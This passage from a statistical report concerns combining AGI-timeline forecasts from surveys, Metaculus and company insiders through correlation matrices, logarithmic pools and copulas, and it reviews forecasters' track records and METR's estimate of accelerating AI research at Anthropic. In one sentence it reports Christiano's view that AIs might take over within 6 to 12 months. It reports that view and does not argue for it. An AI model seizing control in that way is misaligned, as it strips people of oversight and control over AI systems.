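| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved maths problem, such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, but without formal verification yet |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and it would have been fairly accurate to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18. Events have moved 70–90% as fast as described in *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very fast progress. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far.

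This scorecard is informal, and Todd had already argued in a March 2025 article that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. The timing also favours his conclusion. By October 2026, AI may already have passed a forecast for the end of the year, which shows the forecast was too low, but no such forecast can be shown to be too high until the year ends. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too optimistic.

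The misses are also less independent than they look. Todd says a big reason his early forecasts were too slow is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue. It did, which made many forecasts wrong at the same time. For estimating a correlation, the six misses are therefore closer to one observation than to six.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers a longer period, and both groups answered the same questions. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four were about AI performance on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

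| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress on all four questions, and the outcome that surprised one group most also surprised the other most. If each group's forecast was a bell curve and these are the probabilities it gave to a result at least as good as the real one, the outcomes were between 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centres and between 0.2 and 1.4 above the experts'. The correlation between the two sets of surprises is 0.98. That is far too high to use for AGI, because it comes from four questions about language models and the two groups had spent months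 sharing arguments.

On climate technology, superforecasters and experts again erred in the same direction, but this time both expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million.

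AI researchers' forecasts have not always been too late either. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from about six years earlier, in which 352 researchers had predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Overall, the forecasts looked about right. The recent errors seem more likely to come from what has happened since 2024 than from a permanent tendency to predict milestones too late.

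Other resolved forecasts partly fit this pattern. An analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of publications. Their error on benchmarks was therefore in the same direction as that of the tournament's two groups. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Forecasters also did well on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, but were 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking.

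One public result helped make the FrontierMath forecast accurate. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, OpenAI's o3 model scored 24% at the end of 2024, more than the median forecaster had expected for the end of 2025. Forecasts made after o3 were much higher and more accurate, because forecasters revised their estimates together in response to it.

### Being biased in opposite directions

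In Todd's comparison, company leaders' forecasts were too fast and the other groups' were too slow, but this doesn't imply that their errors are negatively correlated. Suppose one thermometer reads two degrees too high on average and another reads two degrees too low. If the sun warms both of them on the same days, their errors rise and fall together. The decision maker should subtract each source's average error, which is its bias, and the correlation describes the errors that remain.

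The gap between leaders and other experts seems to last. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which introduced LEAP, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Todd's observation would let a regulator estimate part of the leaders' bias. If what they expect in six months takes six to 18 months, their forecasts of the wait are too short by a factor of up to three, or 1.1 log years. Todd calls this only a little too optimistic, which is fair for waits of a few months. For a forecast wait of 2.5 years, the same factor could add five years.

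Murphy and colleagues also found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them each made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts. This suggests that the experts are overconfident. As with the survey's respondents, positively correlated errors make the disagreement between experts smaller than each expert's own error, so experts who judge their uncertainty correctly should state a variance larger than the disagreement. The two are about equal, so either the experts' errors are uncorrelated, which the tournament makes hard to believe, or the experts understate their uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5, their true error variance would be twice what they state.

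### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

In November 2026 many forecasters changed their dates within days of each other. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their main conclusions. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

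METR thinks most of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because staff answered quickly and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Infobae also reports that METR has doubts about its own estimate, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate the improvement, and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

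Few people outside Anthropic can check the estimate, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Other data suggest a smaller effect. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its rate of progress. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

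The report still led to large revisions. According to thezvi, Lifland moved his median for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Counting from the end of 2026 to the middle of each year, the wait fell from 3.5 years to half a year, or by 1.9 log years. His co-authors all moved to 2027 too. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, also revised his view, and Christiano said that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Shane Legg raised his probability in the same month, though it isn't clear that METR's estimate was the cause.

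thezvi moved his own forecasts only slightly, and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that many of the others were making up for not having updated earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said that AI was speeding up their work. But METR's own team hadn't expected a large speed-up, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

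### Revising together and being wrong together

When forecasters all move their dates after one report, their revisions are highly correlated. But the error covariance matrix depends on the correlation between their errors after the revision, which can be lower than before. An accurate report removes part of a mistake they all shared, while an inaccurate one that they trust too much gives them all the same new mistake.

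Suppose two forecasters each have an error variance of 0.64, of which 0.32 comes from a shared mistake about the pace of progress and 0.32 from their own individual mistakes. A report then estimates the shared mistake, and both forecasters adjust for it. In the last two rows of the table, the report's estimate itself has an error variance of 0.64.

| What the forecasters do | Standard deviation of each error | Correlation between the errors |
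|---|---|---|
| Neither reads the report | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Both use an exact report | 0.57 | 0 |
| Both use a noisy report and allow for the noise | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Both take a noisy report at face value | 0.98 | 0.67 |

In the last three rows, the two forecasters revise by the same amount, but the correlation between their errors ranges from 0 to 0.67. If thezvi is right that people were catching up with good evidence, November's revisions should have made errors smaller and less alike. If OpenAI's smaller figure is closer to the truth for the whole industry, and the forecasters gave METR's estimate too much weight, the revisions made their errors larger and more alike. Nobody will know for some time which account is better.

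Neither possibility affects the three forecasts in the running example, which all came before METR published its report. The report will matter when a regulator replaces those forecasts with newer ones. A Metaculus median and an insider's forecast from December 2026 might both depend heavily on METR's estimate, while the survey would not.

### From benchmarks to the date of AGI

No AGI question has resolved yet, so shared error has to be estimated from short-run questions. Some of the causes of error should be the same for both. People who extrapolate METR's chart to predict a benchmark score also use it to predict AGI, and people who are slow to believe a new trend are probably slow in both cases.

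Short-run questions probably understate the effect of unforeseeable events. Little usually happens in 18 months to upset a forecast of a benchmark score, but a war, a depression or a long pause in AI development could happen in the 16 years to the survey's median. This makes errors in AGI dates more correlated than errors in benchmark forecasts. But resolved AI questions may also exaggerate how correlated forecasters' errors are, because most concern language models, whose scores have all risen for the same reasons.

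AGI also requires things that benchmarks don't measure. The last obstacle might be reliability over months of work, or judgement about which research is worth doing, and forecasters might expect these too early even if they expected progress in maths too late. Researchers, platform forecasters and insiders could all make this opposite error together. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risks, and the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that short-run accuracy gives little evidence about whose long-run judgements are more credible.

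The size of a short-run error is no better as a guide. In December 2024, AI researchers expected AI to take about 30 years to solve an unsolved maths problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. If September's result holds up, it took less than two, an error of about 2.8 log years, which is nearly three times the standard deviation the running example gives to the survey. But this is the most striking miss in Todd's comparison, so it is a poor basis for choosing a standard deviation.

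Resolved questions are therefore better evidence for the sign of the correlations than for their size. They make a correlation of zero or below hard to defend for any pair of sources, but they don't show whether the true value is closer to 0.4 or 0.7.

### Judging the correlations

The regulator has to choose the numbers by judgement, and people can do this with some skill. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) ran two experiments comparing six ways of getting people to judge how strongly two variables are related. Asking directly for a correlation was more accurate than the other methods. People also found it easier, their answers varied less, and they were not prone to mathematically impossible answers. Experience with the variables and training in the method each helped somewhat, as did averaging the answers from several methods.

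The experiments could measure accuracy because the right answers were known. Nobody has experience with errors in AGI dates, so a regulator should expect to do worse than the people in the experiments. The advice to use more than one method still applies, so a regulator can estimate a correlation from its causes, ask several people to estimate it directly, and average the results.

The ranges below start from the correlations that unforeseeable events alone would produce, with a surprise of 0.4 log years for the low end and 0.55 for the high end. They then add an allowance for shared evidence and for forecasters reading each other's work. The allowances are a judgement, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

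| Pair | Unforeseeable events alone | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and platform | 0.20 to 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Platform and insiders | 0.29 to 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Survey and insiders | 0.23 to 0.43 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The survey and the platform both depend on public evidence, and AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters have underestimated progress on benchmarks. This supports a correlation between their errors as high as 0.7. The correlation could be as low as 0.3 because the two sets of answers are 19 months apart, and because the survey's forecast date depends so much on the wording of the question that a large part of its error is probably unique to the survey.

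The platform and the insiders get the highest correlation range. Their forecasts are less than three months apart, and Metaculus forecasters can read everything that company leaders say in public. A mistake about the next few years, such as trusting METR's chart too much, would also have a large effect on both. A correlation of 0.4 would make sense if insiders learn a lot from unreleased models that outsiders don't know, or if much of the platform's error comes from the robotics condition in its question.

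The survey and the insiders have the least in common. The survey is the oldest of the forecasts and under-represents researchers at the leading companies, and its question about every task sets a much higher bar than Hassabis' definition. The low end of the correlation range therefore allows only for unforeseeable events. The high end of 0.6 would require AI researchers and company leaders to share many beliefs about what current methods can achieve.

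The three correlations also have to be consistent with each other. If the platform had a correlation of 0.9 with both the survey and the insiders, the survey and the insiders would need a correlation of at least 0.62. Every combination of low and high values in the table is consistent.

The gap between the survey and insider forecasts is some evidence against a correlation at the top of the range. Their medians, 16 years for the survey and 2.5 for the insiders, are 1.86 log years apart. A gap at least that large would occur about 2% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, compared with about 9% with a correlation of 0.2. A regulator who prefers 0.6 should probably also think that one of the two sources has an uncorrected bias.

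## How do the correlations change the combined median and spread?

Once a regulator has chosen the correlations, it can combine all three sources. Measured from the end of 2026, the forecasts are 16 years for the survey, 6 for the platform and 2.5 for the insiders, with error standard deviations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 log years. If these numbers stay fixed while the correlations change, only the correlations can move the combined date. The results are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

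Five matrices show most of the ways the correlations can change the combined median and spread. The independence matrix sets every correlation to zero. The close-pair matrix gives the platform and the insiders a correlation of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.3, which suits a regulator who thinks that Metaculus forecasters mostly follow company leaders. Two more matrices use the same correlation for every pair, 0.6 in one and 0.8 in the other. The equal-covariance matrix gives every pair a covariance of 0.40, as would happen if some mistake or surprise shifted all three log medians by the same amount.

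### The calculation with every correlation at 0.6

The covariance of the platform and the insiders, for example, is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336.

| S | Survey | Platform | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Platform | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.336 |
| Insiders | 0.42 | 0.336 | 0.49 |

Inverting a table of this size by hand is tedious, but there is a shortcut when all the correlations are equal. The inverse of the correlation matrix then has one number all the way down the diagonal and another number everywhere else. For three sources, these are:

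diagonal = (1 + ρ) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ)) = 1.6/0.88 = 1.818

elsewhere = −ρ / ((1 − ρ)(1 + 2ρ)) = −0.6/0.88 = −0.682

Dividing each entry by the standard deviations of its row and column gives the inverse of S. For example, the entry for the platform and the insiders is −0.682/(0.8 × 0.7) = −1.218.

| Inverse of S | Survey | Platform | Insiders | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.818 | −0.852 | −0.974 | −0.008 |
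| Platform | −0.852 | 2.841 | −1.218 | 0.771 |
| Insiders | −0.974 | −1.218 | 3.711 | 1.519 |

The row sums add up to 2.282, so the weights are −0.004 for the survey, 0.338 for the platform and 0.666 for the insiders. The combined log median is:

−0.004 × 2.773 + 0.338 × 1.792 + 0.666 × 0.916 = 1.205

The combined median is 3.3 years, and the spread (standard deviation) is 1/√2.282 = 0.66 log years. On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points are 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. Dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.28 × 0.66), or about 2.3, therefore gives a 10–90% range of 1.4 to 7.8 years.

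### Five dates from the same three forecasts

| Matrix | Weights (survey, platform, insiders) | Median | Spread in log years | 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.22, 0.34, 0.44 | 5.0 years | 0.47 | 2.8 to 9.2 years |
| Close pair | 0.25, 0.10, 0.64 | 4.4 years | 0.64 | 1.9 to 10.0 years |
| Every correlation 0.6 | 0.00, 0.34, 0.67 | 3.3 years | 0.66 | 1.4 to 7.8 years |
| Every correlation 0.8 | −0.30, 0.34, 0.96 | 1.9 years | 0.67 | 0.8 to 4.6 years |
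| Every covariance 0.40 | 0.10, 0.25, 0.66 | 3.7 years | 0.68 | 1.6 to 8.9 years |

The median moves from January 2032 under independence to December 2028 when every correlation is 0.8. The regulator's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 rises from 13% to 75%, even though the sources' forecasts are the same. These two matrices fall outside the ranges that seemed plausible for these sources. The other three fall inside them, and their medians still differ by more than a year.

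The spread jumps from 0.47 to at least 0.64 once the correlations are substantial, then barely changes. It can't exceed 0.70, the insiders' own standard deviation, because the regulator could always ignore the other two sources. When the correlations are all equal, the spread peaks at 0.68, at a correlation of about 0.75. Once a regulator accepts that the errors are clearly correlated, the exact correlations affect the median much more than the spread.

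### Why higher correlations favour the insiders

When every pair has the same correlation, adding up a row of the inverse shows that a source's weight is proportional to:

(1/σᵢ) × (1/σᵢ − k), where k = ρ/(1 + 2ρ) × (1/σ₁ + 1/σ₂ + 1/σ₃)

The values of 1/σ are 1 for the survey, 1.25 for the platform and 1.43 for the insiders, and the same k is subtracted from each. Under independence k is zero, and each source's weight is proportional to 1/σ². As the correlation rises, k rises, which shrinks the smallest value by the largest proportion. At a correlation of 0.6, k is 1.003, so the survey's value falls to just below zero and the insiders' falls to 0.43.

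The platform's weight stays at about a third for any equal correlation up to 0.9, so in this example the insiders gain almost exactly the weight that the survey loses. The combined date moves earlier because the insiders' date is the earliest and the survey's is the latest.

The survey's weight reaches zero when the correlation equals 1/(σ₁/σ₂ + σ₁/σ₃ − 1), where σ₁ is the survey's standard deviation. Here that is 1/(1.25 + 1.43 − 1), or 0.596. The threshold was 0.8 with only the survey and the platform. It is lower now because the survey has to add information beyond two other sources, which together are more precise than the platform alone.

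Without the survey, and with a correlation of 0.6, the platform and the insiders would give a combined median of 3.4 years. If this forecast is too late by some amount, the matrix implies that the survey is, on average, too late by the same amount. The gap between the survey and the other two therefore contains no information about whether the other two are right, so the regulator loses nothing by leaving the survey out. This result seems strange for a survey of 1,580 researchers, but it follows from a standard deviation and three correlations that many people would accept.

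### A date earlier than any source

At a correlation of 0.8, k is 1.13, so the survey's weight is clearly negative. The combined median is 1.9 years, earlier than the insiders' 2.5. If that is right, the survey's median is too late by a factor of 8.3, the platform's by 3.1 and the insiders' by 1.3.

This pattern is unsurprising under the matrix. If the errors share a cause and every correlation is the same, the cause moves each source in proportion to its standard deviation, so it moves the survey 1.43 times as far as the insiders. The three forecasts happen to be in the same order as their standard deviations, with the most uncertain source giving the latest date. In the model, this order is evidence that the shared cause has made all three forecasts too late, so the model corrects them all to earlier dates.

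The regulator could reject this result in at least two ways. One is to forbid negative weights, which drops the survey and leaves a median of 2.9 years. Another, which Clemen and Winkler (1986) tried in *Combining Economic Forecasts*, is to move any combined forecast outside the range of the sources to the nearest source. Here that would give the insiders' 2.5 years.

Clemen and Winkler had good reason to want such a rule when they combined forecasts of American economic growth from four leading econometric models, whose errors had correlations between 0.82 and 0.96. In one extreme case, with a matrix estimated from only five past errors, the normal model combined forecasts ranging from 3.3% to 8.5% into a forecast of −9.0%. Actual growth was 6.8%. With twenty past errors, the rule reduced the normal model's average absolute error by 4.5%, while a plain average of the four forecasts reduced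 it by 9.2%.

The disagreement among the AGI forecasts is another reason to doubt such a high correlation. If every correlation were 0.8, three forecasts would disagree this much less than 1% of the time, compared with about 30% if they were independent.

### What the sources share

In the close-pair matrix, the platform loses weight instead of the survey, falling from 0.34 to 0.10, because at a correlation of 0.8 its forecast mostly repeats the insiders'. Combining the two gives a spread of 0.69, barely narrower than the insiders' 0.70 alone. The survey is less correlated with both, so it gains a little weight, which keeps the median at 4.4 years. A regulator who switched from assuming independence to this matrix would move the median by only seven or eight months but would be much less sure of it.

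With every covariance at 0.40, the correlations are 0.50 for the survey and platform, 0.57 for the survey and insiders, and 0.71 for the platform and insiders. They average about 0.6, yet the median is 3.7 years rather than 3.3, and the survey keeps a tenth of the weight. Because the shared error shifts every source equally, a survey forecast that is later than the others is no evidence that all the forecasts are too late.

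Subtracting the shared variance of 0.40 from the three sources' variances of 1.00, 0.64 and 0.49 leaves separate variances of 0.60, 0.24 and 0.09. Their reciprocals are 1.7, 4.2 and 11.1, which add up to 16.9 and give the weights in the table. The combined variance is 1/16.9 + 0.40 = 0.46. Without the shared error, the spread would be 0.24 log years. Nearly all of the regulator's remaining uncertainty therefore comes from the shared error, which can't be detected by comparing the three sources.

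Allowing for some shared mistakes moves the combined median later. The 20-month correction earlier in this report, for trusting METR's time-horizon chart too much, came to 0.51 log years for the insiders, 0.25 for the platform and 0.10 for the survey. Suppose a mistake of about that size, in either direction, is the only thing the three errors share. A wide gap between the insiders and the survey then suggests that the insiders are too early, and the combined median is 5.2 years, slightly later than under independence. Whether positive correlations move the combined median earlier or later therefore depends on which source the shared mistake affects most.

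### If the insiders are less sure

The insiders have the most influence because the example assumes that they have the smallest errors. That assumption is easy to doubt, because company leaders' dates may be far from the truth and there is little evidence for the figure of 0.7. The table shows the results with an insider standard deviation of 1.2, and then with 0.8 for all three sources, keeping each source's median the same.

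| Correlation of every pair | Insiders 0.7 (as before) | All three sources 0.8 | Insiders 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 years | 6.2 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.6 | 3.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| 0.8 | 1.9 years | 6.2 years | 9.0 years |

When the insiders are the least precise source, rising correlations move the combined median later. The insiders' weight falls from 0.21 under independence to about zero at a correlation of 0.6 and −0.29 at 0.8, and because they give the earliest date, lowering their weight makes the combined median later. The platform is the most precise source in this case, and its weight rises from 0.48 to 1.14 over the same range. Whether "correlated errors imply shorter timelines" therefore depends on which source the calculation assumes to be most accurate.

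If the sources have equal standard deviations and equal correlations, the correlation doesn't affect the median. Each source has a weight of one third, and the combined median is the geometric average of 16, 6 and 2.5 years, which is 6.2 years. Clemen and Winkler think it is reasonable to treat forecasters as interchangeable, with the same variance and the same correlations, when there isn't enough data to estimate the variances and the forecasters are all in the same "league". They also tested a Bayesian version that starts from a covariance matrix with this structure and adjusts it using past errors. It did about as well as the plain average and much better than the basic normal model. For AGI there are no past errors, so this method would stay at 6.2 years. With the correlation of 0.7 that they used, the spread would be 0.72.

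Clemen and Winkler suggest that interchangeability might hold only among forecasters of the same type, and a survey, a platform and a group of insiders are three different types. But a regulator who can't defend a ranking of the three can make a fair case for a median of 6.2 years, which is later than any median in the five-matrix table.

### How people have averaged AGI forecasts so far

The best-documented attempt to combine AGI forecasts with explicit weights comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It reviewed forecasts from around 2022 for AGI or comparably powerful "transformative" AI. Eight staff members weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it, and Epoch AI averaged their weights.

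Epoch AI treated forecasts from formal models and forecasts from people separately. It combined the five models in a linear pool, giving half of the weight to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power AI will need by comparison with brains and evolution. Individual staff members' weights for that report ranged from 14% to 83%. The pooled median was 2089, with a 10–90% range of 2032 to 3022.

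Epoch AI used the linear pool because the models start from different assumptions. Each weight is the probability that a model's assumptions are correct, and the average then follows from the rules of probability. This is a good argument when at most one model can be right. It doesn't fit a survey, a platform and a group of insiders, which aren't rival theories and could each have part of the evidence.

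For the five forecasts made by people, Epoch AI used the weighted geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Like the logarithmic pool, this rule is more sensitive than a plain average to probabilities near zero.

| Forecast | Epoch AI's weight | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team with a strong forecasting record | 0.40 | 2043 |
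| Metaculus | 0.23 | 2039 |
| Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 2059 |
| Combined | 1.00 | 2045 |

The dates are outdated. Metaculus's forecast, for example, has moved seven years earlier since then. The choice of combination rule didn't matter much for these five forecasts. Epoch AI's combined chance of arrival by 2050 is 57%, the same as a plain weighted average of the probabilities. The models' dates are much further apart, and Epoch AI warns that their combined result is sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the rule.

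Neither rule allows for overlap between forecasts. Cotra based her personal forecast on her biological anchors model, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models in the review, so a mistake in Cotra's report could well affect both forecasts. Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Epoch AI's staff judged how far to trust each forecast individually, but nobody asked them how much the forecasts overlapped. To fill in a covariance matrix, the decision maker has to estimate that overlap, even if only by guessing.

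Epoch AI also fitted a curve to each of the individual forecasts by eight members of Samotsvety and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds, which gave a median of 2043 and a 90% point of 2104. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the usual argument for log years and concluded that it justifies a geometric average of the dates but not of the probabilities. The commenter fitted a straight line to the probabilities against the logarithm of the time until AGI, and got a median of 2042 and a 90% point of 2148. The two medians are one year apart, but the 90% points are 44 years apart.

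### Pools and the normal model compared

The table shows these rules applied to the three-source example, with equal weights where a rule needs them. Adamczewski used the rule that takes the middle curve at each date to summarize the AI Impacts survey, though he was quite uncertain which rule suited the survey best.

| Rule | Median | 10–90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 5.7 years | 1.5 to 29 years |
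| Geometric mean of odds | 5.6 years | 2.1 to 14.1 years |
| Median of the three curves | 6.0 years | 2.2 to 16.7 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 5.0 years | 1.8 to 14.2 years |
| Normal model, independence | 5.0 years | 2.8 to 9.2 years |
| Normal model, every covariance 0.40 | 3.7 years | 1.6 to 8.9 years |

The median of the three curves matches the platform's forecast at almost every date, because that forecast lies between the other two. The linear pool gives a one-in-ten chance that AGI takes 29 years or more, and almost all of that probability comes from the survey.

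The logarithmic pool has the same median as the normal model with independent errors, and this is no accident. For bell curves, a logarithmic pool with weights qᵢ has these properties:

precision = q₁/σ₁² + … + qₙ/σₙ²

centre = (q₁x₁/σ₁² + … + qₙxₙ/σₙ²) / precision

If every q is 1, these are the formulas for independent sources, which add up the evidence behind the three forecasts. If every q is 1/3, the formulas average that evidence, as the equal-weight pool does. The centre stays the same because the 1/3 cancels, but the precision is a third as large, so the spread is √3 times as wide and rises from 0.47 to 0.81.

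Because experts' evidence usually overlaps a lot, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends weights much smaller than 1. It also cites research from 2014 in which weights adding up to 2 did well on real forecasts. With three sources, each would get a weight of 2/3, which leaves the median at 5.0 years and gives a spread of 0.57.

Conversely, for any matrix, the normal model gives the same answer as a logarithmic pool in which each weight qᵢ is source i's row sum times its variance.

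| Matrix | Survey | Platform | Insiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Close pair | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 1.53 |
| Every correlation 0.6 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 1.23 |
| Every correlation 0.8 | −0.66 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Every covariance 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 1.26 |

The sum of the weights measures roughly how much evidence the regulator thinks there is, counted in sources. For the three plausible matrices it is between 1.2 and 1.5, which is closer to the ordinary logarithmic pool's 1 than to the 3 for independent sources. The ordinary pool is therefore a better guess about the amount of evidence than treating the sources as independent. However, it weights the sources equally, while the normal model uses the correlations to take most of the weight away from whichever source adds least.

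*Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2015) compares three other ways to choose the weights, using an example with four experts. One method picks the weights that make the pooled distribution as uninformative as possible, which gave all the weight to a single expert. Another puts a probability distribution on the weights themselves, which gave the four experts almost equal shares. For the three AGI forecasts, the least informative pool is the survey alone, with its median of 16 years, because its distribution is the widest. None of the three methods accounts for whether the experts' errors are related.

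No choice of correlations can make the normal model's spread as wide as the equal-weight pool's 0.81. With these standard deviations, the widest spread the model can give is 0.70, the same as the insiders'. If the regulator thinks 0.81 is about right, they must think the sources' errors are larger than the example assumes. Raising all three standard deviations by a fifth while keeping the correlations fixed widens the equal-covariance spread from 0.68 to 0.81. The median stays at 3.7 years because the weights don't change.

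## What do copulas add to the normal model?

The normal model turns the sources' forecasts into a single bell curve in log years, whatever their shapes. That curve is a poor fit for forecasts with long right tails, as many AGI forecasts have. Measuring in log years removes only part of the skew. On the occupations question in 2023, the AI researchers' 80% point was 2.2 log years after their median, while their 20% point was only 1.2 before it.

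The single bell curve is also a strange answer when two confident forecasts are far apart. Clemen and Winkler give the example of forecasts of 2 and 10. If each is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are unrelated, the normal model centres its answer on 6 with a standard deviation of 0.71. It gives an 84% chance to values between 5 and 7, although each expert gave that range only about 0.1%. Most people would instead conclude that one of the experts was badly wrong.

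### Allowing for a badly wrong forecast

Under a normal distribution, an error of four standard deviations or more has a chance of about 1 in 16,000. Lindley (1983), in *Reconciliation of Probability Distributions*, considered several people who each state a mean and a standard deviation for the same quantity. He argued for replacing the usual calculation, which assumes normal errors, with one that uses t-distributions. A t-distribution looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, and its degrees of freedom control how heavy they are. With four degrees of freedom, an error of four scale units or more has a chance of about 1 in 60.

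If two unrelated errors both have t-distributions with ν degrees of freedom and a width of s, the posterior under a flat prior is:

p(θ | x₁, x₂) ∝ [1 + (θ − x₁)²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2) × [1 + (θ − x₂)²/(νs²)]^(−(ν+1)/2)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this curve has one peak, midway between the forecasts, if they are less than 2s√ν apart, and two peaks if they are further apart. For forecasts of 2 and 10, with s = 1 and ν = 4, the threshold is 4 and the gap is 8, so the curve has two peaks, at about 2.5 and 9.5. Each is about three times as high as the dip at 6.

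The survey and the insiders in the three-source example are 1.86 log years apart. With four degrees of freedom, they would keep two peaks only if each had a width below 0.46, and the example gives them standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.7. A group expecting AGI in 2028 and another expecting it in 2060 would produce two peaks with widths of up to 0.7. (These AGI calculations, and the ones below, are illustrative.)

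### Separating shape from dependence

A t-distribution changes the shape of the errors in one particular way. A copula lets every source keep whatever shape it has. It is a joint distribution for several numbers, each of which, taken alone, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, says that any joint distribution of continuous quantities splits into their separate distributions and one copula:

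joint density = copula density × product of the separate densities

In *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions*, Jouini and Clemen (1996) use this to let the decision maker model each source's bias and precision in that source's own distribution, and the dependence between sources in the copula.

Save (2025), in *Decoupled Copula Models*, a master's thesis on combining expert judgements, sets out the derivation step by step. Let q be the true log wait, mᵢ the log median that source i stated, and Mᵢ the log median it might have stated. Fᵢ is the source's published curve and fᵢ its density. Jouini and Clemen assume that, whatever the true date is, the gap q − Mᵢ has the same distribution as the source's own uncertainty about its median. The probability that the source would state a median of m or less is then:

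P(Mᵢ ≤ m | q) = P(q − Mᵢ ≥ q − m) = 1 − Fᵢ(q − m + mᵢ)

At the median that the source really did state, this is 1 − Fᵢ(q), and the density is fᵢ(q). For example, if AGI arrives at the date where the insiders' curve reaches 90%, they would have stated a median this early only one time in ten. Sklar's theorem joins these separate densities into a likelihood, and with a flat prior the result is:

p(q | m₁, …, mₙ) ∝ c(1 − F₁(q), …, 1 − Fₙ(q)) × f₁(q) × … × fₙ(q)

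This is Morris' rule with a copula density, c, in place of the joint calibration function. Mitchell shows that the joint calibration function becomes a copula when every source is calibrated. Save notes that the derivation would give Fᵢ(q) instead of 1 − Fᵢ(q) if the copula described the errors rather than the medians. The choice makes no difference for the normal copula, or for Frank's copula with two sources. With a lopsided copula, using Fᵢ(q) would swap the cases where the sources are jointly too early and those where they are jointly too late.

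With unrelated errors, the result is again the plain product of the densities, which was far too confident for the three AGI sources. The normal model is another special case, as Mitchell proves. Suppose every forecast is a bell curve with centre xᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and write uᵢ = (q − xᵢ)/σᵢ. Let bᵢⱼ be the entries of the inverse of the correlation matrix. The normal copula, which is the copula of a joint normal distribution, has the density:

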